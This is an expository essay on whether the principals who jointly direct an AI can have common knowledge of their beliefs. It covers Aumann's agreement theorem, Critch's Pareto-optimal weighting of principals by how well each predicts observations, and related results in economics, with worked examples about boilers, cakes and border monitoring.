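# Can Parties Who Jointly Direct an AI Have Common Knowledge of Their Beliefs?

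## Joint control of an AI, priors and common knowledge

A jointly controlled AI acts for several parties, called its principals, which may be people, companies or states. Before the system starts work, the principals have to choose its policy, the rule that determines what it does after any sequence of observations and earlier actions. They will bargain over the policy if they want different things, or if they want the same thing but have different expectations about the world. Some designs handle differing expectations by assuming that each principal knows what the others believe, knows that the others know this, and has stopped revising its own beliefs. Since the 1960s, philosophers and economists have studied whether real parties ever reach this condition.

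A couple, Ann and Ben, buy a household robot and must tell it what to do about the boiler. Both want a warm house and neither wants a gas leak, but Ann thinks there is a one in two chance that the boiler has a faulty valve, while Ben thinks the chance is one in three. A rule that the robot should shut the boiler down at the first odd smell will seem about right to Ann, but Ben will think it leaves the house cold too often. The same problem arises when two states jointly direct a system powerful enough to run much of their defence. If one government expects a third country to break a treaty within the year and the other does not, they will disagree about whether the same instructions are prudent or provocative.

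*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two cases: a couple sharing a domestic robot, and two nations, allies or adversaries, sharing an extremely powerful AI. If bargaining fails, Critch expects the parties to use separate machines, which could lead to conflict between household robots, or to an arms race between nations that leaves each side less time to make its system safe. In a later podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch added that sharing powerful technology is fairer, and that parties who can share it need not fight over it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) also applies its analysis to contracts, treaties and joint ventures, since a corporation, like an AI, can act for several principals.

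### Priors, posteriors and partitions

Suppose Ann and Ben's boiler comes from one of four production batches, and at first both thought each batch equally likely. Batches 1 and 4 left the factory with a faulty valve. Ann then read the legible part of the serial number, which told her whether the boiler came from one of the first two batches or one of the last two. Ben learned from the manufacturer only whether it came from batch 4. Each knows what the other checked, but neither has been told what the other found. The boiler is in fact from batch 1. The arithmetic comes from an example in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which labels the four states with Greek letters.

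| Batch | Starting probability | Faulty valve? | Batches Ann cannot tell apart | Ann's estimate of a fault | Batches Ben cannot tell apart | Ben's estimate of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1/4 | yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | no | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | no | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

A party's prior is the set of probabilities it starts from, before taking its own evidence into account, which here is a quarter for each batch. Its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. In Bayesian updating, the party rules out every state that its evidence excludes and scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Ann's evidence leaves batches 1 and 2, so her posterior for a fault is (1/4) ÷ (1/2) = 1/2. Ben's leaves batches 1, 2 and 3, so his is (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3.

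A party's information partition divides the possible states into cells, and the party cannot tell apart states in the same cell. Ann's partition is {1, 2} and {3, 4}; Ben's is {1, 2, 3} and {4}. In this framework, a party knows a fact if it holds in every state of the cell that contains the true state. Ann and Ben also have a common prior, meaning that they started from the same probabilities. This is a strong assumption about two people, and even stronger about two governments, but where it holds, any difference between their posteriors comes from what they have since observed.

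### Two definitions of common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge when every party knows it. It is common knowledge when every party also knows that every party knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student arrives already knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows. When one student says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

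The term "common knowledge" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how people coordinate. As Vromen (2023) explains in *Reasoning with reasons*, Lewis begins with a public state of affairs, such as an announcement. Everyone must have reason to believe that it holds, and it must indicate to everyone both that everyone has reason to believe this and that the fact in question is true. It follows that everyone has reason to believe the fact, reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it, and so on without end. People can have these reasons without working through them. These conditions don't guarantee that the fact is true, which is why Lewis later called the name "unfortunate". Most later writers define common knowledge in terms of knowledge instead of reasons to believe.

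Lewis's derivation needs one more premise, and it matters for joint control. The parties must have reason to believe that their background information and standards of inference are similar enough for the public event to indicate the same things to all of them. A couple in one kitchen will usually meet this condition, but two governments looking at the same satellite photograph may not.

Aumann replaced the chain with a single test. Merging overlapping cells from the two partitions until none overlap produces the partitions' finest common coarsening, also called their meet. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout the cell of the meet that contains the true state. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) describes this procedure as "zigzagging" between the partitions. The sociologist Morris Friedell had published a mathematical treatment some years before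 Aumann, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but economists took up Aumann's.

The zigzag is short in the boiler example. Ann's cell {1, 2} lies inside Ben's cell {1, 2, 3}, which shares batch 3 with Ann's other cell, {3, 4}. These overlaps connect all four batches, so the meet has a single cell containing all of them. Ann and Ben can therefore have common knowledge only of what is true of every batch.

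Ben's estimate is one third, and he knows this. Ann knows it too, because under either batch she considers possible, the manufacturer would have told Ben that the boiler was not from batch 4. Ben's estimate is therefore mutual knowledge, but it fails Aumann's test because Ben would be certain of a fault if the boiler were from batch 4.

Following the chain step by step gives the same result and shows where it fails. Ben cannot rule out that the boiler came from batch 3. If it had, the serial number would have left Ann with batches 3 and 4, and she could not have told whether Ben's estimate was one third or one. So Ben does not know that Ann knows his estimate, even though she does know it.

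The two definitions match in general for the same reason. Each "knows that" in the chain adds states in which the fact must hold. The first adds the states in Ann's cell, the second adds those in every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, and the third adds those in every cell of Ann's that overlaps these. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state that such steps can reach, and Aumann proved that these states make up exactly one cell of the meet. The test assumes that the parties know each other's partitions, as Ann and Ben know each other's line of enquiry. Aumann argues that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how information reaches each person.

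A well-known puzzle that Aaronson retells suggests that even a break far up the chain can matter. A hundred children with muddy foreheads sit in a circle, each able to see the other ninety-nine. Their teacher asks anyone who knows that their own forehead is muddy to stand up, and however often the teacher asks, nobody does. Then the teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy, which every child could already see, and resumes asking. At the hundredth request all the children stand. With only two children, each could reason, "If my forehead were clean, the other child would have seen that, concluded from the announcement that hers was muddy, and stood up at once." The announcement changed the children's behaviour by supplying the missing links in the chain.

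### Knowing the policy, knowing the beliefs, knowing that they differ

It matters, then, exactly what the parties have common knowledge of. *Common Knowledge* (Geanakoplos 1992), a survey for economists, treats common knowledge of events, actions, optimization and rationality as distinct hypotheses. With a shared AI, it is easy to confuse common knowledge of the AI's policy with common knowledge of the parties' beliefs about the world, or of the mere fact that those beliefs differ.

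Critch assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and, separately, of one another's posteriors. Common knowledge of the policy is much easier to achieve. Principals who sign a contract at the same table, each holding the text and watching the other sign, have about as good a basis for common knowledge in Lewis's sense as is possible, at least to the extent that the text determines what the machine will do.

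But a contract need not reveal what anyone believes. Ann may accept a clause that shuts the boiler down at any smell of gas because she thinks the valve may well be bad, while Ben may accept it because he thinks the valve is probably fine and the clause will rarely apply. Bargaining does reveal something about beliefs, since a principal who fights hard for a clause presumably expects it to matter. A principal who sees this has a reason to misrepresent their beliefs, and Critch lists the honest reporting of beliefs among the problems still to solve.

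The boiler example also shows that people can have common knowledge that they disagree without having common knowledge of their beliefs. Ann's estimate is one half whichever batch is the true one, while Ben's is one third for batches 1 to 3 and certainty for batch 4. Their estimates differ in every case, so by Aumann's test it is common knowledge between them that they disagree. But it is not common knowledge what Ben believes, or even which of them is more worried. Similarly, two governments could publicly disagree about a third country's intentions while each guesses at how far apart their views are.

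People in ordinary disputes may lack common knowledge even of their disagreement. Filan suggested to Critch that people in a dispute often both know they are in one. Critch replied that they may be using words or concepts differently without having checked, in which case both are wrong about what they disagree on.

### Settled disagreement and moving beliefs

A joint design can treat the principals' differences in belief as fixed only if those differences are common knowledge and no party wants to revise its beliefs after learning what the others believe. Critch describes this settled disagreement as an equilibrium and calls the assumption "critical", because without it one should expect beliefs to shift during bargaining as each side watches the other.

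Critch and Russell make the same assumption, but they call the principals' beliefs at the moment of the agent's creation "priors", where Critch writes "posterior". Both terms refer to the beliefs that remain once the principals have responded to one another, which are posteriors by the definitions above. Calling them "priors" can mislead, because two principals can hold different posteriors without ever having had different priors, as Ann and Ben do.

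Beliefs are moving if they would still change with further talk, evidence or thought about what the others believe. Ann's and Ben's are moving, although each already knows the other's number. Suppose Ben honestly says aloud that he puts the chance of a fault at one third. Ann learns nothing about the boiler from this, but it is now common knowledge that the batch is not 4. If the batch were 3, Ann could now work that out, and her estimate would drop to zero. So when she replies that she is still at one half, Ben rules out batch 3 and moves to one half himself, though neither has mentioned the serial number or the telephone call.

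Talking is only one way that principals' beliefs can change. A principal who knows that the other has seen things she has not will treat the other's beliefs as valuable information, and Critch suggests that she might even give up some control over the AI in exchange for it. Critch also pointed out to Filan that people and computers change their beliefs just by thinking, without any new observation, which an ideal Bayesian never does.

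People disagree about whether the principals of a shared AI can have common knowledge that their beliefs differ. One view is that they can, and that they can then choose a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off, each judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell's mathematics rests on this view. Others start from Aumann's theorem that if parties share a prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. They conclude that honest parties cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. A third view is that the parties' beliefs never fully become common knowledge. The Alignment Forum post *contra common knowledge* argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, and Critch, three years after relying on the assumption in his mathematics, told Filan that common knowledge of one another's beliefs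 was "very unrealistic".

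## The case for building on a settled disagreement

Two parties who openly disagree about the world can still choose a policy for a shared AI, and each can expect more from it than from a policy that ignores their disagreement. Critch proved the theorem behind this claim in 2017. It shows that when principals have different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal AI must judge what is good for each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and must shift weight towards the principal whose beliefs better predict what the AI observes. Critch and Russell gave a clearer derivation in the same year, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) then tried the theorem on a simulated robot in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

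### Harsanyi's fixed weights

An older theorem, from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), gives a simpler rule. It applies to people who rank gambles by expected utility. They give each outcome a number, its utility, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. If a group also ranks gambles this way and always respects a preference that all its members share, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, which for two members is w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. An AI's two principals would only have to bargain over the weights, and the AI would maximise the same sum from then on.

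The rule is robust in its own setting. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a group violates its members' shared preferences only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

But Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of each gamble. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that this excludes much of what people disagree about, since they may all want peace and prosperity and still differ over how to get them. Economists who dropped the assumption reached impossibility results. In general, no single set of probabilities and single utility function lets a group respect every unanimous preference unless one member dictates.

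### A bet with a cake

In the papers' main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gives a utility of 0 to getting no cake, 20 to half and 30 to all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, while Bob thinks the reverse.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Before the cake arrives, both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour with the cake as the stake. The robot can follow nine policies without tossing a coin, and these six matter most:

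| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs | Bob's expected utility, by his |
|---|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| half each | half each | 20 | 20 |
| half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot carry out this bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The colour doesn't affect these scores, so Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if r is below 1/3, and they share in between. At 1/3, splitting ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could break the tie by colour, but Alice would still never get more than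 half, and the same is true of Bob at 2/3. So no fixed weights give both of them more than 20.

Critch told Filan that the point of Pareto-optimality is to keep negotiations from failing. Each party has a fallback, the best it can get without a deal, and a plan that isn't Pareto-optimal may needlessly give someone less than that. If Alice and Bob could each get a utility of 25 on their own, both would reject an equal split but accept the bet.

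### From two outlooks to one decision problem

The general result represents each principal's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting on incomplete information. In a POMDP, the AI cannot directly see the state of the world. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. A principal's POMDP contains their probabilities for the starting state, for how actions change the state, and for what the AI will observe in each state, along with the utility they give to each possible history of the world. The two POMDPs must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that any policy can run in either. Everything else can differ, including which states each principal thinks are possible.

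Each principal can now calculate a policy's expected utility from their own POMDP. If these utilities are E₁ and E₂, each policy can be plotted as the point (E₁, E₂). In the papers, the AI can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies and then keep to its choice. Its expected utilities are then a weighted average of those of the two policies, so every point on the straight line between them is also available. This makes the set of available points a convex polygon.

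A policy is Pareto-optimal if its point is on the polygon's upper right boundary, where one principal can gain only if the other loses. Because the polygon is convex, every point on this boundary maximises w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some pair of weights that add up to one. Conversely, if both weights are above zero, any policy that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal. If one weight is zero, this holds only under the looser definition that Critch and Desai and colleagues use, in which a policy is optimal unless another is better for both principals. In the cake example, the bet maximises the sum when Alice's weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

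Pareto-optimality doesn't determine the weights. As Critch notes, a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal, but two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. Even with fixed weights, more than one policy may be optimal. If Alice's weight is exactly 9/11, the bet ties with the policy worth 29 to her and 18 to Bob, and the principals have to choose between the two policies some other way.

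E₁ and E₂ are calculated before the AI has seen anything. To find out what the AI should do later, Critch combines the two POMDPs into an imaginary third one. A coin that the AI never sees comes up "Alice" with probability w₁ and "Bob" with probability w₂. If it comes up "Alice", the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the right one to maximise; otherwise, Bob's beliefs and utility function apply. A policy's expected utility in this third problem is w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, the same sum as before. So the best policies for the two principals are those that would be best for a single owner who was unsure how the coin had landed.

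Critch calls the coin "merely a fiction", and neither principal has to believe in it. The coin avoids the impossibility results because it links beliefs to preferences. The combined problem has one set of probabilities, but the coin determines which utilities apply.

The last step uses two textbook facts about single decision-makers. One is Bellman's principle of optimality, by which an optimal policy always takes the best action given what has happened so far, assuming that it will also act optimally later. The other is Bayes' rule. The AI's observations are evidence about the coin, and the probability that it came up "Alice" is proportional to w₁ times the probability that Alice gave to those observations. At each step, therefore, the AI must choose the action that maximises

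w₁ × P₁(o | do(a)) × E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂ × P₂(o | do(a)) × E₂[U₂ | h]

Here o stands for everything the AI has observed, a for its past actions and h for the two together. P₁(o | do(a)) is the probability of the observations under Alice's outlook, with the actions held fixed, so neither principal gains weight by predicting the AI's own choices. E₁[U₁ | h] is the utility that Alice would now expect from the action under consideration. Critch and Russell work backwards from the final step, because the best action now depends on what the AI will do next.

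If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal. The common factor then doesn't affect which action is best, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case.

### How the weights move

Suppose two governments start with equal weights, and their shared AI checks a border for foreign troops once a month. The more worried government thinks the AI has a 0.6 chance of seeing troops each month, and the calmer one thinks the chance is 0.4. Both treat the months as independent. If the AI sees troops in the first month, it multiplies the worried government's weight by 0.6 and the calmer one's by 0.4, so the weights are now 60 to 40. A second sighting makes them 69 to 31. After a third, the products are 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, or about 77 to 23. A month without a sighting would then return the weights to 69 to 31. Ten sightings in a row from the start would leave the calmer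 government with less than 2% of the weight.

Each government expects to gain from this rule. The worried government sees a 0.6 chance that its share will be 60% after the first month and a 0.4 chance that it will be 40%, so it expects 52% on average. The calmer government makes the same calculation with the roles reversed and also expects 52%. They can't both be right, but the rule appeals to both when they sign.

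Critch describes such a policy as settling a bet at every step, so that the principals cannot find any further bet that the policy could settle and both would want. The bets concern only what the AI observes. A government that understands a foreign leader's motives better gains no weight from this unless it also better predicts what the AI will see. In Critch's first version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about the tint that the robot's sensors will register, and the cake's real colour is irrelevant.

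Economists had already found a similar pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied Pareto-optimal ways of dividing consumption over time among people with different beliefs. They found that whether a person keeps a share in the long run depends on how accurate their beliefs are and how much they value the future.

### The robot on the ice

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which a robot moves across a grid. Principal 1 wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, with a 0.2 chance that each move takes the robot to the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers computed the policy approximately, by finding good actions for a sample of 331 belief states.

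When every move succeeded, the robot set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner, then changed direction at the ninth frame, after eight moves, and went to goal 1. Principal 2 had given each success a probability of only 0.8, so eight successes cut Principal 2's weight relative to Principal 1's to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of what it had been. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero and lost all weight at once, so the robot went to goal 2. Being certain is much riskier under this rule than being fairly sure, because a weight that falls to zero stays at zero whatever it is later multiplied by.

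The researchers also estimated what the losing side would expect from the deal, since a party that expects little from the AI may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each position along the robot's path, they ran 100 simulations in which the losing principal's beliefs were true, and averaged the rewards. When every move succeeded, Principal 2 still expected a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the robot turned away at frame 9, when the estimate fell sharply. This optimism was reasonable given Principal 2's beliefs, because each new move might fail, and a single failure would have given Principal 2 all the weight. On slippery ice, Principal 1's expectations collapsed after the first move.

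The experiment confirms that a machine can follow the rule and that its priorities shift as the theorem requires. But the robot always knew where it was on the grid, and the researchers wrote both principals' beliefs themselves. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its referees' reviews (2018). One referee asked for tests in which the robot cannot see everything, and two others asked how a designer would obtain real people's beliefs in the precise form the method needs.

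### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Some economists deny that a group should act on a unanimous preference when its members have contradictory reasons for it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which would be fatal. A man with these utilities prefers to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6. Both men put theirs at 85% or more, so both prefer the duel, but at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. The economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity".

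The bet on the cake has the same structure. If Alice and Bob both gave a probability p to red, the bet would be worth 30p to her and 30(1 − p) to him. The total would be 30 whatever p was, compared with 40 for splitting the cake. The bet looks better than splitting only when they use different probabilities.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a stricter test for when one option is better for everyone. All the parties must prefer it, and there must be a single belief that would justify the preference for each of them. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would need a p above 2/3 to prefer the bet to splitting the cake, and Bob would need one below 1/3.

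Shared beliefs don't always remove the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Two politicians with the same range can still support the same policy for reasons that conflict in both beliefs and values.

These objections apply most directly to a government or planner who decides on behalf of other people. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say only that society should not cite the men's agreement as its reason for endorsing the duel, not that the duel should not take place. The principals of a shared AI decide for themselves, and they can walk away. If a designer forbids bets, Alice and Bob will not share a robot when each can get 25 alone. For two nations that would otherwise race to build separate military systems, a bet that one of them will regret may be better than no deal.

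That argument supports allowing such bets, but it doesn't show that they are fair. Critch told Filan that the theorem is a description and not a recommendation, partly because following it would penalise people for being wrong when they signed. One NeurIPS referee also doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality if it meant accepting an unfair result.

### What the theorem needs to know about beliefs

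Critch's paper and Critch and Russell's paper both assume a settled disagreement, in which the principals' posteriors are common knowledge. A footnote in each relaxes this condition, requiring only that the principals have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the AI cannot mediate in some way. In these footnotes, both papers also call for future work that would help principals attain common knowledge or remove the need to assume it.

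Desai and colleagues prove the same theorem without requiring the principals to know each other's beliefs. In their paper, "the common knowledge assumption" refers only to the policy. The proof takes two POMDPs as given, plots the expected utilities, introduces the imaginary coin and applies Bellman's principle and Bayes' rule. None of these steps depends on what Alice knows about Bob. The theorem would hold even if the two had never met and had each sent their beliefs privately to the robot's manufacturer.

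The assumption matters when someone wants to use the theorem to design a real system. The policy is Pareto-optimal by the beliefs the principals supplied, and the assumption is meant to ensure that they still hold those beliefs after learning each other's. Suppose Alice hears that Bob is 90% sure the cake will be green, and this lowers her probability of red from 90% to 50%. The bet is now worth only 15 to her, and she would rather split the cake. If Bob also moves to 50%, splitting is better for both of them, so the bet is no longer Pareto-optimal. But a robot still using their original probabilities will give the whole cake to one of them.

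The principals can keep learning from the world, and only their responses to each other have to be settled. Each principal's POMDP already specifies how that principal's expectations should change with anything the AI observes, and the recursion uses the updated expectations at every step.

A settled disagreement is most plausible when the principals have shared all their evidence and still disagree because they started from different priors. Alice then learns something about Bob from his 90%, but nothing new about the cake, so she has no reason to change her mind. Bob has no reason to change his either, and both can know this. But if Bob is confident because he called the baker, his number is evidence about the cake, and the 90% that Alice gave the robot is out of date as soon as she hears Bob's number.

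## The case that honest parties cannot knowingly keep disagreeing

Bob's confidence is evidence for Alice even if he never mentions his call to the baker. Aumann proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, however much their evidence differs and even if neither knows what the other's evidence was. He published the theorem "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place.

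### Aumann's proof

Let E be the event and C the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Merging cells never splits one, so C consists of whole cells of Alice's partition. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it has the same value, q, in each of them. E therefore takes up a fraction q of the probability of each cell, and so of C as a whole. This means Alice's posterior equals the probability of E given C.

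C also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so by the same steps his posterior equals the probability of E given C. Since they share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so their posteriors are equal.

Suppose C has a probability of 0.5 and consists of two of Alice's cells, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. If she gives E a probability of 40% in both, the part of E inside C has probability 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2. Bob's evidence may divide C differently, into cells with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. If he also gives E the same probability in both of his cells, that probability times 0.5 must equal 0.2, so it is also 40%.

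Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, point out that parties with a common prior can't even have common knowledge of which of them has the higher estimate. Each party's estimates, averaged over C, equal the probability of E given C, so if one party's estimate is never below the other's, the two can never differ. Ann and Ben could have common knowledge that they disagreed about the boiler only because neither was the more worried in every case. Two governments with a common prior can't have common knowledge of which of them is more worried about a third country.

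A similar theorem covers actions. The survey *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) retells a story about two detectives from the same police school, who would reach the same conclusion from the same clues. They investigate a murder separately, then tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but nothing about their clues. Once both plans are common knowledge, the plans must be to arrest the same person.

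This works if the detectives' shared rule obeys the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would arrest the butler whatever a blood test showed should also arrest him without the test. But the principle has to hold in a strong form. Suppose there are three suspects, A, B and C. The rule is to arrest the culprit if known, to arrest the alphabetically first remaining suspect if exactly one has been cleared, and otherwise to arrest nobody. A detective who has cleared only C plans to arrest A. A colleague with no clues plans to arrest nobody, and hearing the first detective's plan doesn't let him rule anyone out. So the two can keep different plans even though they follow the same rule.

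### Talking until the estimates match

Aumann's theorem applies only once the posteriors are common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how conversation can make them so. Two parties with a common prior take turns stating their estimates of the probability of an event. After each statement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have given a different figure and replies with an updated estimate.

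If there are finitely many states, the two parties must reach the same estimate after finitely many steps. Each statement may rule out some of the states that are still publicly possible, but this has to stop eventually. From then on, each party's own estimate would be the same in every remaining state. Both estimates are then common knowledge, so they are equal.

For example, someone draws a number from 1 to 9, each equally likely, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is either 3 or 4. Alice learns whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows which ranges the other could be told. The number is in fact 1, and Alice speaks first.

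| Statement | Numbers for which the speaker would have said something else | Numbers still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9 (she would have said 0) | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6 (he would have said 0) | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4 (she would have said 1) | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Alice and Bob learn nothing new about the number from the first two statements, since Alice could already work out that Bob's estimate was 1/2, and Bob could work out that hers was 1/3. But the statements make it common knowledge that the number is between 1 and 4, so Alice's second "1/3" gives Bob information that her first did not. If the number were 4, Bob's reply would have ruled out 5 and 6 for her, and she would now be certain. When she repeats "1/3", Bob learns that the number isn't 4 and lowers his estimate to 1/3.

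Someone who stopped listening after the third statement might wrongly think that Alice and Bob had heard each other out and were sticking to their views. So a repeated opinion doesn't show that a disagreement has settled. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that no fixed number of repetitions is enough to show it either. For any n, however large, there is a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and agree at the next. The proof doesn't establish how long such conversations usually need to be.

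The parties need not meet in the middle, because this process isn't haggling. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who start by giving a proposition a 75% chance of being true. After separate experiments, one is at 86% and the other at 71%. They exchange these figures and move to 78% and 88%, so the second scientist goes past the first one's 86%. After another exchange, both are at 78%. The proposition is false, so the research and discussion have left them slightly further from the truth than when they started.

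Parties can also agree without sharing all their useful evidence. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) gives an example with two firms, each of which knows only whether it is making a profit. If all four combinations of profit and no profit are equally likely, each firm puts the chance that they are in the same position at 1/2, and this is common knowledge. The firms learn nothing from each other's estimates, but they could settle the question by telling each other whether they are profitable.

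Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. With probability 1, the parties reach in a single step the estimate they would have reached by pooling all their evidence. This is because different evidence almost always leads to a slightly different estimate, so an exact estimate reveals the evidence behind it.

In practice a figure may reveal much less about the evidence behind it. Aumann imagines two people estimating the chance that a coin will land heads, who start by considering every possible bias equally likely. If one has seen a single head and the other a single tail, their estimates are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other saw one toss, both move to 1/2 after exchanging estimates. But three heads and a tail would also give 2/3, and a head and three tails would also give 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, neither can tell from the first exchange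 how strong the other's evidence is, and they may have to keep exchanging estimates.

### Predictable disagreement and dishonesty

A common prior also restricts how parties can disagree during a conversation. Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that neither party can publicly predict whether the other's next opinion will be higher or lower than its own, even if new private evidence arrives in the meantime.

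Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives an example in which Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies with 90%. If they share a prior, someone who knows only that prior and what they have said should expect Bob to move to 90%, rather than just to 10% or 15% out of respect for her judgement. He might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but his possible replies average 90%.

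This follows from the same averaging as in Aumann's proof. Across the states in which Alice would have said 90%, the event has a probability of 90%. Bob's evidence divides these states into smaller groups, and his reply is the probability of the event within one of them. His possible replies, weighted by the groups' probabilities, must therefore average 90%.

The number game shows that Hanson's word "publicly" is needed, and that Aaronson's version, which also covers Alice's private expectation, is too strong. When Alice first says 1/3, she knows that Bob will answer 1/2. An onlooker knows only that the number is between 1 and 6. Bob would say 1/2 for four of these numbers and 0 for the other two, so the onlooker expects 1/3 on average. Alice also cannot make her prediction public without making it false. If she told Bob that his answer would be higher than hers, he could work out that the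 number was between 1 and 3, and he would answer 1/3.

Real disputes are much more predictable. Cowen and Hanson imagine two witnesses to a speeding car, John and Mary. If John says the car is six years old and Mary then says three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will still be above three. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. In their sense, a disagreement can be dishonest without any lying, if it arises mainly because the disputants break standards of rationality that they profess and apply to others.

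Cowen and Hanson's standard forbids self-favouring priors, which lead people to think that they reason better than others before they have any evidence of it. People object to favouritism in others, such as when a judge stays on a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator favours his own son for an award. Yet Cowen and Hanson cite one survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People with such priors can disagree about almost anything, because each can attribute the disagreement to the other's weaker reasoning. Cowen and Hanson think that self-deception usually keeps people from noticing that they have these priors.

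Cowen and Hanson also estimate how many people could be free of the fault. If one in ten thousand of two billion people were free of it, and each had a hundred long conversations with others chosen at random, about a thousand pairs should no longer have dishonest disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair, leaving aside cults and fans. But a thousand pairs among two billion people would be easy to miss, so this argument is much weaker than their argument from predictability.

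Honest people may also fail to converge because they don't trust each other. *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* repeats the charge of dishonesty but concedes that disagreement can persist if one party wrongly believes the other has some aim besides the truth. Aumann had made a related point in 1976, that people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic bias. Cowen and Hanson reply that if both parties think there is only a small chance of such problems, their estimates can differ only a little. Two friends looking at a car may think the chance is small, but rival governments have good reason to think it is large.

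### Why informed people should refuse a bet

Suppose Alice puts the chance of an event at one half and Bob puts it at one third. A ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens then seems worth 50 cents to her and 33 cents to him, so both would be happy for Bob to sell it to Alice for 40 cents. But as Lehrer and Samet note, offering to bet reveals information. If Bob is willing to sell, Alice has a reason to think the event less likely, and if she is still willing to buy, Bob has a reason to think it more likely. If they keep revising their estimates, the estimates become common knowledge and therefore equal, and either Alice or Bob turns the bet down.

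Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version called the no-trade theorem. Traders who dislike risk start with a Pareto-optimal division of goods, and then each receives private information. Their beliefs may now differ, but it can't be common knowledge that they all want to make another trade. They have already made every trade that could serve their needs or insure them, so they could only be trading in the hope of winning a bet, and the other side's willingness to take that bet is evidence that they might lose it.

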